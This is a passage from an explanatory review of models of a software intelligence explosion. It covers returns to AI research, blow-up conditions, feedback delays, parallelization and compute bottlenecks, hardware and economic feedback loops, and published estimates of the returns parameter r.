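Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. In one, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, which changes the probabilities by only a percentage point or two. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, but they think the rise is probably because they also raised the initial returns and the distance to the ceiling to suit the earlier starting date.

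Forethought calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trusts its results to one significant figure at most. The assumption that r falls steadily is especially questionable. Davidson and Houlden say that returns might fall much sooner, or might stay near their initial level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

Whether r falls or stays constant makes a large difference even with all four inputs at their medians. If r falls steadily, the pace of progress peaks only about 30% above its initial level, and the first year brings a little over four years of progress. If r instead stayed at 1.2 all the way to the ceiling, software would make the full eleven years of progress in under eleven months.

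## What delays and other growth curves do to the threshold

In the standard equation, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+ε). If its proportional growth rate rises at all under this equation, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord asks how much this result depends on the choice of a power law. With other growth curves, or with a delay in the feedback loop, the proportional growth rate can keep rising forever while efficiency remains finite at every date.

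### Speeding up without blowing up

Ord replaces the power law with an unspecified function f, which stays above zero:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain in A then takes a time equal to that gain divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting efficiency A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

A blows up at t* if the integral is finite, and never blows up otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It is equivalent to the doubling times having a finite sum.

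If f(A)/A rises without limit, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and growth outpaces every exponential. But the doubling times can shrink towards zero and still add up to an infinite total. In Ord's example, f(A) = A log A, successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Under a power law with ε above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total is always finite.

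When A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, the logarithm of A doubles at regular intervals, so A itself is squared each time. If a population of AI researchers took a year to grow from a thousand to a million, it would reach a trillion after the second year and a trillion trillion after the third. This doubly exponential growth is extremely fast, but the population remains finite at every date.

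Few functions behave this way. Raising either A or log A to a power above one brings the blow-up back. Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, but replies that nobody knows the true form of f, and that A log A could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this form for the same reason, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

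This is a weak objection to the standard model. Duplicated work and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas could easily push growth out of the zone, and the standard model already includes both. Ord treats the zone as more than a minor point only because the time each improvement takes makes it much wider.

### Loops that run in steps

An AI system doesn't improve the research workforce until someone has trained it, tested it and put it to work. Ord compares this delay to the one in the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time".

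If the generation time is fixed, a blow-up is impossible, however large the gain from each generation. By any given date, the loop has run only a finite number of times, and each run has added a finite amount. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some positive minimum.

For example, suppose λ is 1, r is 2 and continuous feedback would double efficiency in the first six months. The standard model then blows up after 20.5 months. Now suppose that the company upgrades its AI researchers only once every three months, so that research effort stays constant in between, and leave the law of motion otherwise unchanged:

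| Months since the start | Efficiency with continuous feedback | Efficiency with upgrades every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 5.8 times | 3.9 times |
| 18 | 68 times | 12 times |
| 24 | past the blow-up | 88 times |
| 30 | past the blow-up | 9,100 times |
| 36 | past the blow-up | 91 billion times |

The upgrade schedule keeps efficiency from becoming infinite and gives the company's overseers about another year, but growth still accelerates. Efficiency rises about 44,000-fold in the last three months of the table, an average of one doubling every six days, even though each generation still takes three months. Real software might well have reached a limit before then.

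Ord therefore warns against confusing doubling time with generation time. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero means growth is faster than exponential, but a blow-up also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

### Generations that keep getting shorter

Shrinking generation times can bring the blow-up back. Ord proves that a loop running in steps blows up if and only if its gains add up without limit and its generation times have a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit in before some date.

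The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the computers would be infinitely fast. The explosive case of Forethought's toy model also runs in steps and meets both conditions.

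Speeds don't have to double every generation for the loop to blow up. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much improvement it needs. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, the blow-up comes after about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total wait grows without limit, so the loop never blows up. It would complete a thousand generations in 15 years and a million in 29.

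Ord gives two examples to show how little the size of each gain matters. In the first, generation times shrink like 1/n and every generation multiplies A by 2^A, but A does not blow up. In the second, generation times shrink like 1/n^1.01 and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, yet A blows up.

The second example also shows how physically unrealistic the conditions are. If its first generation took a year, the blow-up would come after about 100 years. Halfway there, A would have risen by only about 69 units, and each generation would already be shorter than the time light takes to cross a uranium nucleus.

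Solomonoff's loop becomes implausible much sooner, because the eleventh generation of computers would have to follow the tenth within 17 hours, including the time to make the chips. Ord adds that improvements in chips have needed ever more labour and capital, which the example leaves out.

### The first nuclear reactor

In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. The multiplication factor is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if this factor is above one and dies away if it is below one. The generation time is the time from one fission to the next one it causes.

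The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, was barely above the threshold. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the atomic bomb project, puts the reactor's multiplication factor at about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed. The Nuclear Museum gives the same figure and says the team let the power reach half a watt.

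At 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. That would be about two minutes if an average generation took a tenth of a second, or about one second if it took a thousandth of a second.

The average depends heavily on a small minority of neutrons. Most, called prompt neutrons, emerge almost instantly when an atom splits, but fewer than one in a hundred emerge later, typically after some seconds. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos report, explains that the early reactors needed these delayed neutrons to sustain their chain reactions. The reactors were easy to control because, slightly above the threshold, the reaction took minutes, or perhaps seconds, to double. If the prompt neutrons can sustain growth alone, the reaction doubles in a small fraction of a second and becomes explosive.

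A nuclear chain reaction and self-improving AI both grow exponentially while the multiplication factor and the generation time stay constant. A nuclear explosion can therefore happen without a finite-time blow-up, and ruling out such a blow-up for AI would not show that people had time to react. The comparison is limited because AI researchers could change both how much each generation improves and how long it takes, while neutrons can't change the design of the reactor.

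### How an explosion might unfold

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI differ in length. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and improving pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the code and instructions that help it carry out tasks, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else improved.

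AI systems could also make training faster, which would shorten the slower loops. Forethought has considered this possibility, and Ord accepts that it could shorten generations considerably before they reached a minimum length.

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might then go through these phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, which is roughly exponential.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and growth speeds up.
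3. Generation times can't fall any further, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. The software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

A minimum generation time produces the middle of this sequence in the explosive case of Forethought's toy model. Suppose no doubling can take less than a week, however many researchers work on it. The first eight doublings go as before and take a little over seven months. The ninth would have taken six days but now takes seven. From then on, efficiency doubles every week until it reaches a ceiling, instead of blowing up in the eighth month.

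The fast exponential phase also assumes that every generation improves the software by the same percentage. Ord finds this plausible but allows for other patterns. Under the standard law of motion with a fixed generation time, the percentage gain stays constant only if r is exactly one. In the example with three-monthly upgrades, where r is 2, the gain per generation rises from 31% to 44,000-fold. With r below one, the percentage gain would shrink from one generation to the next. The new exponential therefore requires the same exact value of r as the old one, unless something else limits how much a growing workforce can do in one generation.

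### Limits on working in parallel

Such a limit could come from the work itself. Under the standard law of motion, more researchers always mean faster progress, even with λ well below one, and a large enough workforce can achieve any growth rate at today's level of technology. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right.

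Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once, but someone has to build it first.

AI research has similar constraints. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. A million AI researchers also need a million useful things to do, and must learn from each other's results. They can't try everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many even to store.

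Trammell therefore adds what the report calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Research effort then counts only up to the amount this technology can absorb.

Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth keep accelerating.

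As a simplification, suppose the total number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, but the number who can work usefully at once grows in proportion to A^p, with p below 1. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(pλ−β), so progress speeds up only if r is above 1/p. If p is 0.8, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.25, and Forethought's median estimate of 1.2 for initial returns is now below it.

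Li and colleagues solved the same equation for a company that moves a growing share of its AI workforce from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety. At an r of 1.39, moving 47% of the workforce by the time efficiency has risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold, is enough to turn the blow-up into exponential growth. Moving a constant share only postpones the blow-up. The results are the same whether the reassigned researchers work on safety or have nothing useful to do.

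*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had already suggested a similar idea, that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to divide. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise lists limits on parallel work among the reasons Jones's law is probably misleading when extrapolated far beyond observed conditions.

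Nobody has measured how strong the limit is for AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than an inability to use them. If so, historical estimates of r would show little sign of the limit. In Trammell's model, an r below one would still rule out an explosion, but an r above one would no longer guarantee it.

AI researchers may also work together better than people do, because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and can share experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use, followed by a new limit. More intelligent researchers could also speed up progress even if their number stayed the same.

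### The threshold with a delay

Delays have a different effect from limits on parallel work. Li and colleagues added one directly to the standard model. A new AI system takes a time D to enter service, so today's research effort depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's software:

dA/dt = θ A(t)^(1−β) [c A(t−D)]^λ

With B standing for A^β, this becomes

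dB/dt = βθc^λ B(t−D)^r

With a delay, the threshold stays at exactly r = 1. If r is below one, proportional growth still slows, and efficiency still grows like a power of time. If r equals one, growth is still exponential but slower. For example, with λ and β both equal to 1, a three-month delay would lengthen a doubling time of 4.5 months to about 6.3 months.

If r is above one, growth still speeds up, but any fixed delay D prevents a blow-up. Li and colleagues proved that the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in each period of length D. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement in roughly that time, and a trillionfold improvement in about the same time again.

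Random timing of improvements doesn't move the threshold either. In the model Li and colleagues studied, chance affects only when the blow-up happens.

The result for delays assumes that every improvement adds to research effort only after a delay. Li and colleagues point out that the result doesn't cover systems in which some improvements feed back immediately. If those immediate improvements had returns above one by themselves, the equations could still blow up. For that to happen, the gains from something like rewriting a scaffold would have to continue indefinitely, which Ord considers very unlikely.

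An infinite value may occasionally be real, depending on what A measures. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works between mistakes. If the system became perfectly reliable at some set of tasks, that average would become infinite on a definite date, though the system might still be bad at everything else. Software efficiency can't become infinite so harmlessly, because it is measured by the research labour it supplies, and an infinite value would mean infinite labour.

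A delay undermines forecasts of a finite speed-up less than forecasts of a blow-up date. Chan and colleagues ask when growth will be ten times as fast as at the start, and a delay can postpone that point without preventing it. In the example with an r of 2, growth reaches that speed after about 18 months with continuous feedback, and after more than two years with upgrades every three months.

Forecasters have used fitted curves before to predict when a quantity would become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, who recount this forecast, noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

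## How remaining human work and scarce computing power move the threshold

The condition that r must exceed one assumes that AI does every research task and that research needs only labour. Without these assumptions, progress can still speed up or slow down, but r alone no longer determines which.

### When people still do part of the research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

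In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve in two ways. It can become more efficient, producing more from each unit of computing power on tasks it already does, or more capable, doing a larger share of the tasks. Both depend on the general level of AI technology, A:

efficiency = c A^η

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the human-only share by μ (mu) percent. The constant c only sets the units, and λ and β keep their usual meanings. In the standard model, A is software efficiency itself, so η is 1.

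One more parameter, σ (sigma), describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, so the tasks complement each other. Suppose AI can do nine tenths of the tasks in unlimited quantity. People can then spend all their time on the remaining tenth and get through ten times as much of it. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so total output rises tenfold at most. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory can also rely more heavily on the tasks that have become cheap, and output can rise up to a hundredfold. In general, the most that people and unlimited AI can produce, compared with people alone, is

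(1 / human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

This human ceiling grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research output also can't exceed the total labour of people and AI, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. In the long run, output grows at the slower of these two rates. Putting this into the law of motion shows that progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λη/β > 1

λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

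Tadepalli calls λη/β the efficiency returns and λμ/((1−σ)β) the capability returns. The smaller of the two replaces r in the formula ε = β(r − 1). When η is 1, the efficiency returns equal λ/β, which is r in the standard model, so only the condition on capability is new.

If only the capability condition fails, people eventually become the bottleneck. Suppose λ is 1 and both β and σ are 0.5, which makes the efficiency returns 2, but AI never learns more than nine tenths of the tasks. If AI starts with as much labour as the human staff, growth speeds up at first, reaching about 2.8 times its initial rate when efficiency has risen 81-fold. Growth then slows, returning to its initial rate once efficiency has risen about 2,300-fold, and continues to slow after that.

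To prevent this, AI has to keep taking over human work. With the same λ, β and σ, it must take over more than 16% of the work that only people can still do each time efficiency doubles. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even though people always have some work left, whereas Aghion and colleagues had emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. If AI did take over the last task, the condition on capability would no longer apply, although Tadepalli did not build the model for that case.

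If only the efficiency condition fails, the company spreads its AI labour too thinly. For example, a company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to supply the AI labour of another 3,000. A more capable AI system lets the humans concentrate on fewer tasks, but the same amount of AI labour must then cover more tasks. Once AI can do three quarters of the tasks, every task gets an equal share of labour, and learning to do the rest adds nothing. Unless efficiency rises, the company never has more than 4,000 researchers' worth of labour, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they enlarge the AI workforce.

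Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns and 3.45 for capability returns. Both conditions hold in about half of the simulations. If the central estimates are right, a regulator who slowed only capability progress would not change the long-run acceleration until capability returns fell below 1.07.

The model still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within each task. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this as a gain in efficiency, as if a company could replace excellent judgement with more ordinary judgement. The objection about Radford still applies to individual tasks, though Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept for them than for research as a whole.

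### When experiments need computing power

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out what their experiments need. The simplest way to include experiments is a Cobb-Douglas product, a formula that economists often use to combine two inputs:

research effort = K^κ × (AI labour)^(1−κ)

K is the fixed amount of computing power available for experiments. The exponent κ (kappa) is computing power's share in research output, so 1% more computing power raises research effort by κ percent. If κ is 0.5, a hundred times as much AI labour produces only ten times as much research effort.

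AI labour is still proportional to software efficiency A, so the proportional growth rate is now proportional to A^((1−κ)λ−β). It rises only if

(1 − κ) r > 1

At κ = 0.5, r must exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill put κ at about two thirds, which requires an r above 3. All their estimates of r are below that.

The estimate of κ is based on how companies spend their money, and it uses a guess that computing power takes between 59% and 75% of research budgets. If a company divides its budget well, an extra dollar buys as much research whether it goes to chips or staff, and κ then equals the share of the budget spent on computing power. But a company that can't find good researchers as fast as it can buy chips will spend more on chips than κ would justify, so this method could overstate κ.

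### A ceiling on the speed of research

The Cobb-Douglas formula implies that a company with enough AI labour can reach any level of research effort, however few experiments it can run. That may be too optimistic. If a company's chips can run only a hundred experiments a month, better planning will make those experiments more useful, but perhaps only up to a point.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is one, the inputs combine as a Cobb-Douglas product. Above one, labour and computing power are substitutes, and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1. Below one, they are complements, so a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort. Near the cap, research effort stays almost constant while improvements keep getting harder, so progress slows for any β above zero, and no finite r can sustain acceleration.

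Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates how much unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress before improvements become harder to find. The calculation uses a standard formula for combining inputs and gives labour and computing power equal weight at the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with unlimited AI labour |
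|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Davidson's main example uses an elasticity of 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. Researchers at Epoch AI had raised the objection using an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about sixfold. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings from about twofold to 100-fold.

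Acceleration would end long before the ceiling. As AI labour grows, κ rises in this formula, and so does the r needed for further acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.83, r has to exceed 2 at the start, about 3.5 once AI labour has grown a hundredfold, and 11 once it has grown 100,000-fold. With r = 3 and λ = 1, progress would accelerate only until AI labour had grown 32-fold, and its pace would peak about a third above the initial level.

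Forethought doubts that elasticities from other industries apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise theirs in days or weeks. In the extreme case, enough of them could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads and need no experiments, though nobody expects this in practice.

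The economic estimates also cover only changes in the number of workers, not workers becoming smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. AI researchers might also find ways to improve AI that need little experimental computing power, and only one of these would have to work.

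Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, so the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Davidson ranks this among the strongest arguments, but it is hard to test because it starts from a judgement about the speed that is in dispute, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

A different argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both labour and experiments double, and the condition becomes r > 1 again. However, small experiments may not show what will work in the largest AI systems. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms don't increase the number they can run, because the gains apply equally to the experiments and the large runs.

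Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at that scale than ten years earlier, yet progress in algorithms had not slowed. But the number of AI researchers also rose over that decade and may have made up for the shortage of experiments. Extra researchers could not have done this if labour and large experiments were strict complements, so the history counts against that assumption but is consistent with a milder bottleneck.

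Davidson concludes that scarce computing power probably won't block an explosion early on but could do so later. Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, software improves at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Opposite answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For each company and year they estimated the number of staff, their average wage, the computing power used for research and its price. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power, then

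log(computing power per employee) = constant + elasticity × log(wage / price of computing power)

The elasticity is therefore visible in how strongly companies shift towards computing power as it becomes cheaper relative to staff.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, yet it took a growing share of research spending, so companies were probably using it to replace human work. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 on this basis, which would leave the threshold at r = 1.

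They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation itself became cheaper. The same spending pattern now suggests instead that extra staff could not replace experiments, because companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

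If the elasticity is that low, an explosion would require β below zero, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and point out that if β were below zero, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion too.

Random error alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because an elasticity of one lies outside the 95% confidence intervals of both estimates (standard errors 0.66 and 0.42). Which estimate applies depends on whether research requires computing power in general or large experiments in particular.

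The data can't settle that question. Whitfill and Wu's only source on research computing power was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of large experiments each company could run constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 relies less on that ratio. But if the simpler version that produced it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

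Better extrapolation from small experiments would help sustain acceleration only if researchers could manage with ever smaller runs as software improved. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but that one-time gain doesn't change the condition for sustained acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and that further research could plausibly improve the methods, but they call the overall evidence on computing power mixed.

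### When hardware and the wider economy join the loop

So far, the number and quality of chips have been held fixed. If AI also improves chips, or earns money that pays for more of them, progress can accelerate even with lower returns to software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Advances in one field of research help the others, and higher economic output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

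In a simplified case, the returns in different fields add together. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chip design, and the supply of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If the returns are 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither field could sustain acceleration alone. But each doubling of research effort eventually yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Together these produce 1.1 doublings of AI labour, which is more than the one doubling needed to sustain acceleration.

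If AI does only part of the chip research, and its work combines with people's as a Cobb-Douglas product, the returns from that research count only in proportion to AI's share. A field with returns of 4 in which AI contributes 5% would add 0.2 to the total, enough to raise software returns of 0.9 to 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

Spending income on more chips strengthens the feedback loop in a similar way. Suppose that whenever better software raises AI labour per chip by 1%, the extra income pays for 0.2% more chips. Total AI labour then rises by 1.2%, and the condition for software alone, r > 1, becomes 1.2r > 1, so an r of 0.84 would be enough.

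Chips that companies would have bought anyway don't lower the threshold, although they keep progress from slowing indefinitely. If r is 0.7 and the number of chips doubles every year regardless of AI progress, software efficiency settles at about 2.3 doublings a year. Acceleration can continue below r = 1 only if the growth rate of the chip supply rises as AI improves.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated. It reached a singularity within six years. Factories and data centres take time to build, so the hardware and economic loops could turn progress that would otherwise fizzle out into an explosion without making much difference in the first few months.

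Davidson and colleagues also found that tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's condition on capability. But Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would hold research back.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for combining feedback loops. It draws each loop as a series of arrows between quantities. An arrow's strength is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the quantity before it. Multiplying the strengths of the arrows in a loop gives the loop's strength, and progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one.

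In the standard model, software efficiency affects its own improvement directly with strength 1 − β, and through the AI workforce with strength λ. The sum of these strengths exceeds one exactly when r does. The threshold of one also applies when the strengths change over time, so progress can accelerate for a while and then slow as a shortage of people, data or computing power weakens one of the effects.

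Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI research was to the threshold in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the overall ability of AI models. They calculated that a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Based on how much AI engineers said the systems helped them, productivity had risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though this rate had recently been increasing.

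They also warn that AI might improve quickly at optimising AI systems without improving as much at other valuable work. The feedback loop could then be strong enough to accelerate algorithmic progress but have only limited effects on the wider economy.

There is still a threshold at one in all these models, but it applies to a combination of several uncertain quantities. For example, suppose chips are fixed, experiments have a share κ in research output, and Trammell's limit on parallel work keeps useful AI labour in proportion to A^p. Progress then accelerates if

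p (1 − κ) r > 1

If r is 1.39, p is 0.9 and κ is 0.2, the product r × p × (1 − κ) is almost exactly one, even though r by itself looks well above the threshold. If each of the three factors could be a fifth higher or lower, the product could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7.

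## Why measured returns fall on both sides of one

Researchers infer r from how fast software has improved and how fast the research behind it has grown, and both are hard to measure. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 3.5, and most of the ranges around them include one.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Under the law of motion, software efficiency grows at the proportional rate θ A^(−β) E^λ. Suppose this rate has stayed constant for years. Efficiency was rising at a rate g_A, so improvements were getting harder to find, which by itself would have cut the growth rate by a fraction β g_A each year. Research effort must have grown just fast enough to make up the loss. If effort grew at a rate g_E, it raised the growth rate by a fraction λ g_E each year. Setting the two fractions equal gives

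r = λ / β = g_A / g_E

The same calculation works with doubling times. In computer vision, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

A percentage error in either growth rate produces about the same percentage error in r. The 9-month figure has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. With the same count of researchers, r would be about 3.3 at 4 months and 0.5 at 25 months.

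Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year by a staff growth rate of 0.86 at leading AI companies, which gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold. These are continuous rates, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and staff by about 2.4. An error of 7% in either rate is enough to put r below one and reverse the forecast.

The ratio can also mislead if growth has not been steady, as with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its research input by 23%, which suggests an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full law of motion to the same history and got 0.83. At that value, an input growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The fitted model therefore implies that Stockfish's faster growth was temporary and that the simple ratio overstated its returns.

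### The published estimates

The table gives the main estimates. The ranges are 90% intervals, except that Tadepalli's is a 95% interval and the chess estimate has a standard error instead.

| Field | Source | Central r | Range | Method and data on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Law of motion fitted to 255 measurements |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Bayesian, one average growth rate |
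| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Bayesian, one average growth rate |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Bayesian, one average growth rate |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Bayesian, one average growth rate |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Bayesian, one average growth rate |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Bayesian, one average growth rate |
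| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Ratio of growth rates, four efficiency rates pooled |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints. All the central values lie within the 0.4 to 3.6 range that Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation, and are far above the 0.25 to 0.32 that economists have estimated for research in the US economy as a whole.

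Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record of progress. Six of the others start from a single average growth rate, which can't determine the parameters without further assumptions. The researchers therefore began with a deliberately wide guess about the parameters and narrowed it to fit that rate. Erdil and colleagues' initial guess gave r a median of exactly one and a 90% range of about 0.03 to 37. Fitting the growth rate narrowed that range a great deal, but a single rate isn't enough to test whether the law of motion describes the field.

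Some of the single growth rates are rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms had doubled in efficiency every two years. They based this on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The highest estimate in the table depends on this assumed rate.

Researchers also disagree about which field is the best guide. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best and the central estimate is below one. Forethought considers computer vision more relevant to the most advanced AI, and the central estimates for computer vision are above one.

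The chess estimate measures research input by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran on proposed changes, so it describes the returns to running more experiments, not to employing more researchers. Volunteers may also have run more tests when gains were easy to find, in which case the estimate would overstate the returns to testing.

### How the language-model estimate flips

Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns for language models in two ways, and the estimates fall on opposite sides of one. When they measured research by the number of published papers, they estimated returns of 1.89, with a range entirely above one.

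They then tried measuring the inputs at OpenAI from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The company's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, and its staff at about 0.85, or 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill weighted the two by computing power's share of about two thirds, so research input grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

They put the growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1, which means that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability fell about threefold each year. The returns are then

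1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The two estimates differ mainly because research input grew at different rates. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, a ratio of 1.89 would mean that research input grew at about 0.58 a year, half the rate at OpenAI.

Neither figure yet allows for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. On the Cobb-Douglas assumption of the previous section, that cuts both to about a third:

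| Measure of research input | r | Returns with computing power for experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
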